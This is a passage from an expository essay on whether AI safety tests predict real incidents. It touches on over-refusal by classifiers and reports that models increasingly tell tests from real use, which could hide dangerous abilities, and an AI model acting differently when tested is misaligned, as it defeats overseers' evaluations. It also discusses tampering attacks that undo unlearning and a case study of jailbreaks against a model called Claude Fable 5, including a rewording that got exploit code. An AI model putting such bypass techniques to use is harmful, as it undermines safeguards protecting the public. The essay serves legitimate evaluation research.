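effective robustness = accuracy on new pictures − β(accuracy on original pictures)

For example, if standard networks with 75% accuracy on the original pictures get 63% on the new ones, another network with the same original accuracy that gets 65% on the new ones has an effective robustness of two percentage points.

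Most networks trained to resist artificial changes to images had little or no effective robustness to natural ones, so high adversarial accuracy was weak evidence that a network would handle the changes it would meet in ordinary use. Training on larger and more varied image datasets improved effective robustness in some cases.

For language models, resistance to one kind of attack can predict resistance to another. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to recover dangerous knowledge that developers had trained models to lose. They used five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which changes a model's activations or weights. Models that resisted tampering also tended to resist prompt attacks that the researchers had left out when making the prediction. Tampering usually recovered at least as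 much knowledge as those prompt attacks did, so it gave a cautious estimate of what they could achieve. At most 16 steps of additional training were enough to undo the leading methods for removing knowledge.

Mishra and colleagues proved that prompts almost never reproduce steered activations exactly, but tampering can still predict which models are easier to attack. However, the tampering study used one laboratory attack to predict another, so it doesn't show that models with better scores have fewer incidents. Outsiders also can't tamper with a model whose weights are private.

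### The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak claims

Claude Fable 5 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a safety test predicted what happened. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but has stronger safeguards. These include filters, called classifiers, that pass suspicious requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic, the US and UK governments and several outside companies had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had warned at release that perfect resistance was probably impossible.

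Soon after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past the restrictions and posted material on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. In its view, Pliny had bypassed the model's own refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, but hadn't defeated the separate classifiers.

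Researchers at Amazon found another technique, which led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same flaws and that every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

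The Amazon technique relied partly on wording. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report at Anthropic's request, told The Atlantic that Fable 5 had refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied, with some further manual steps, when asked to "fix this code". Willison (2026) quotes her calling this "the model working as intended".

In a simple rewording test, the model would fail this seed prompt. But if Moussouris is right, helping to fix the code was correct and the refusal was the mistake. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. A rewording that gets a request just past these classifiers may therefore do no harm.

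Others thought the safeguards had failed. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". 0DIN, a company that sells jailbreak testing, reported that 11 jailbreaks it already knew about worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. But the suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, so the true number may be higher.

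Whether Fable 5 failed in its first three weeks depends on the definition of failure:

| What counts as a failure | Did Fable 5 fail by June 30? |
|---|---|
| Any answer that the safeguards should have blocked | Yes |
| Help with cyberattacks that weaker models can't give | No, according to Anthropic |
| A universal jailbreak | No known case |

The tests before release had looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, and their result held up. But the public had access to Fable 5 for only about three days of those three weeks, so attackers had little time to prove the testers wrong.

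The tests also couldn't rule out a later success. SecurityWeek reported that one part of the testing, a program that paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, ran for over 1,000 hours without anyone finding a universal one. If such discoveries come at a constant rate, finding none in 1,000 hours shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 333 hours. After release, 1,000 equally skilled people trying for one hour each could still find three.

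The export controls ended on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. It had added a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. A worst-case score from early June would therefore not have described the July product.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are drafting a four-part scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. It would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. An ordinary attack success rate counts every success equally, so it can't distinguish the Amazon result from a universal jailbreak.

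A narrow bypass can have large consequences. One report of such a bypass led to a 19-day suspension of a model that Anthropic said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic maintained that the technique gave attackers nothing new.

### What studies of benchmarks have found

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), test results before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, a problem it calls an "evaluation gap". Tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. The report adds that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, which most fixed-prompt scores don't test.

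Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on the share of answers that pass or fail, 89% use fixed data, and 68% test single exchanges instead of longer conversations. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm. Hardly any check their scores against real outcomes, so a lower failure rate on such a benchmark needn't mean proportionally less harm.

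Yu and colleagues show which other figures are needed to turn a safety score into an expected loss. GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, failed on 0.6% of copyright requests in HarmBench. They assume that a medium-sized service receives 3.6 million prompts a year and that about 1% of them are similar requests, which gives about 216 failures a year. If 0.2% of those failures lead to a legal claim, the service can expect about 0.4 claims a year. At an average cost of $31,591 per claim, the expected yearly loss is about $14,000. Yu and colleagues offer this only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Only the 0.6% comes from the safety test, and a tenfold error in any one factor would change the result tenfold.

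The number of users can matter more than differences between models. In a small trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. Yu and colleagues still estimated that the burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because they assumed that ChatGPT reaches 59% of the teenagers concerned and Claude 3%. They didn't observe actual harm.

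Benchmarks also can't all be good predictors of which models will cause the most incidents if they rank those models very differently. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* ranked 13 open-weight models using several combinations of prompts and graders. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but one model in the middle moved nine places. Rankings from different benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy.

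Companies may not depend on public benchmarks to predict incidents after release. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks. Those working in industry said their decisions drew on red teaming, user logs and user feedback, not on published benchmarks. One had released a benchmark and never learned whether anyone used it. Five interviews are too few to show how common these experiences are.

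### The data a direct test would need

Neither Williams and colleagues nor these studies of benchmarks compare worst-case scores with records of incidents. To make that comparison, researchers would need the fixed-prompt score, the neighborhood average and the worst-case score for the same seed prompts across many models. They would have to record these scores before each release, so that nobody could choose the neighborhood after seeing the incidents, and test each model with the same safeguards that users will get.

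They would also need to know how much people use each model. A model with half the failure rate and ten times as many users will have about five times as many incidents. For ordinary use, the right measure is the number of conversations on each topic. For attacks, it is the number of attackers and how often each one tries. A simple way to combine the data is

expected incidents = amount of use × e^(a + b₁A + b₂W)

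Here A is the average failure rate in the neighborhoods, W is the share of seeds with at least one failure, and the researchers estimate a, b₁ and b₂ from past releases. If the formula predicts incidents in new releases better with W than without it, the worst-case score provides information that the average doesn't.

The incident records have to use one definition of harm and separate minor cases from severe ones. Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on the frequency and severity of harms remain limited, even for well-documented problems such as AI-assisted fraud. The records also depend on how hard each company looks. If one company detects half of its incidents and another detects a tenth, equal counts would mean that the second had five times as many incidents. To estimate what monitoring misses, people would have to review a random sample of the conversations it didn't flag.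 They should also use a different grader from the one that produced the safety scores, since a shared blind spot would make the scores look more predictive than they are.

Fixes after release also make it harder to compare scores with incidents. If a worst-case test finds a jailbreak and the developer blocks it, the fix may prevent the incidents that the score predicted. A developer may also add stronger safeguards to a model that scores badly, or never release it. The study would therefore need a dated record of every change to the model and its safeguards, and new scores after each major change.

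Another obstacle is that researchers would need data on many models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between scores and incident rates, they would need about 29 models if the correlation were 0.5 and about 85 if it were 0.3. They could get more data from each model by comparing topics, for example by checking whether topics where the model fails more often under rewording in the laboratory, such as fraud, also have more failures in real conversations. That would test whether the scores identify a model's weak points, but not whether they rank models correctly.

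Severe incidents are rare, so estimating their rate takes the most data. An estimate accurate to within about 20% requires around 25 incidents. If one conversation in 10 million leads to a severe incident, observing that many would take about 250 million conversations with models that have similar safety scores. Developers hold nearly all such conversations privately, and WildChat, the public substitute in OpenAI's study, contains about a million.
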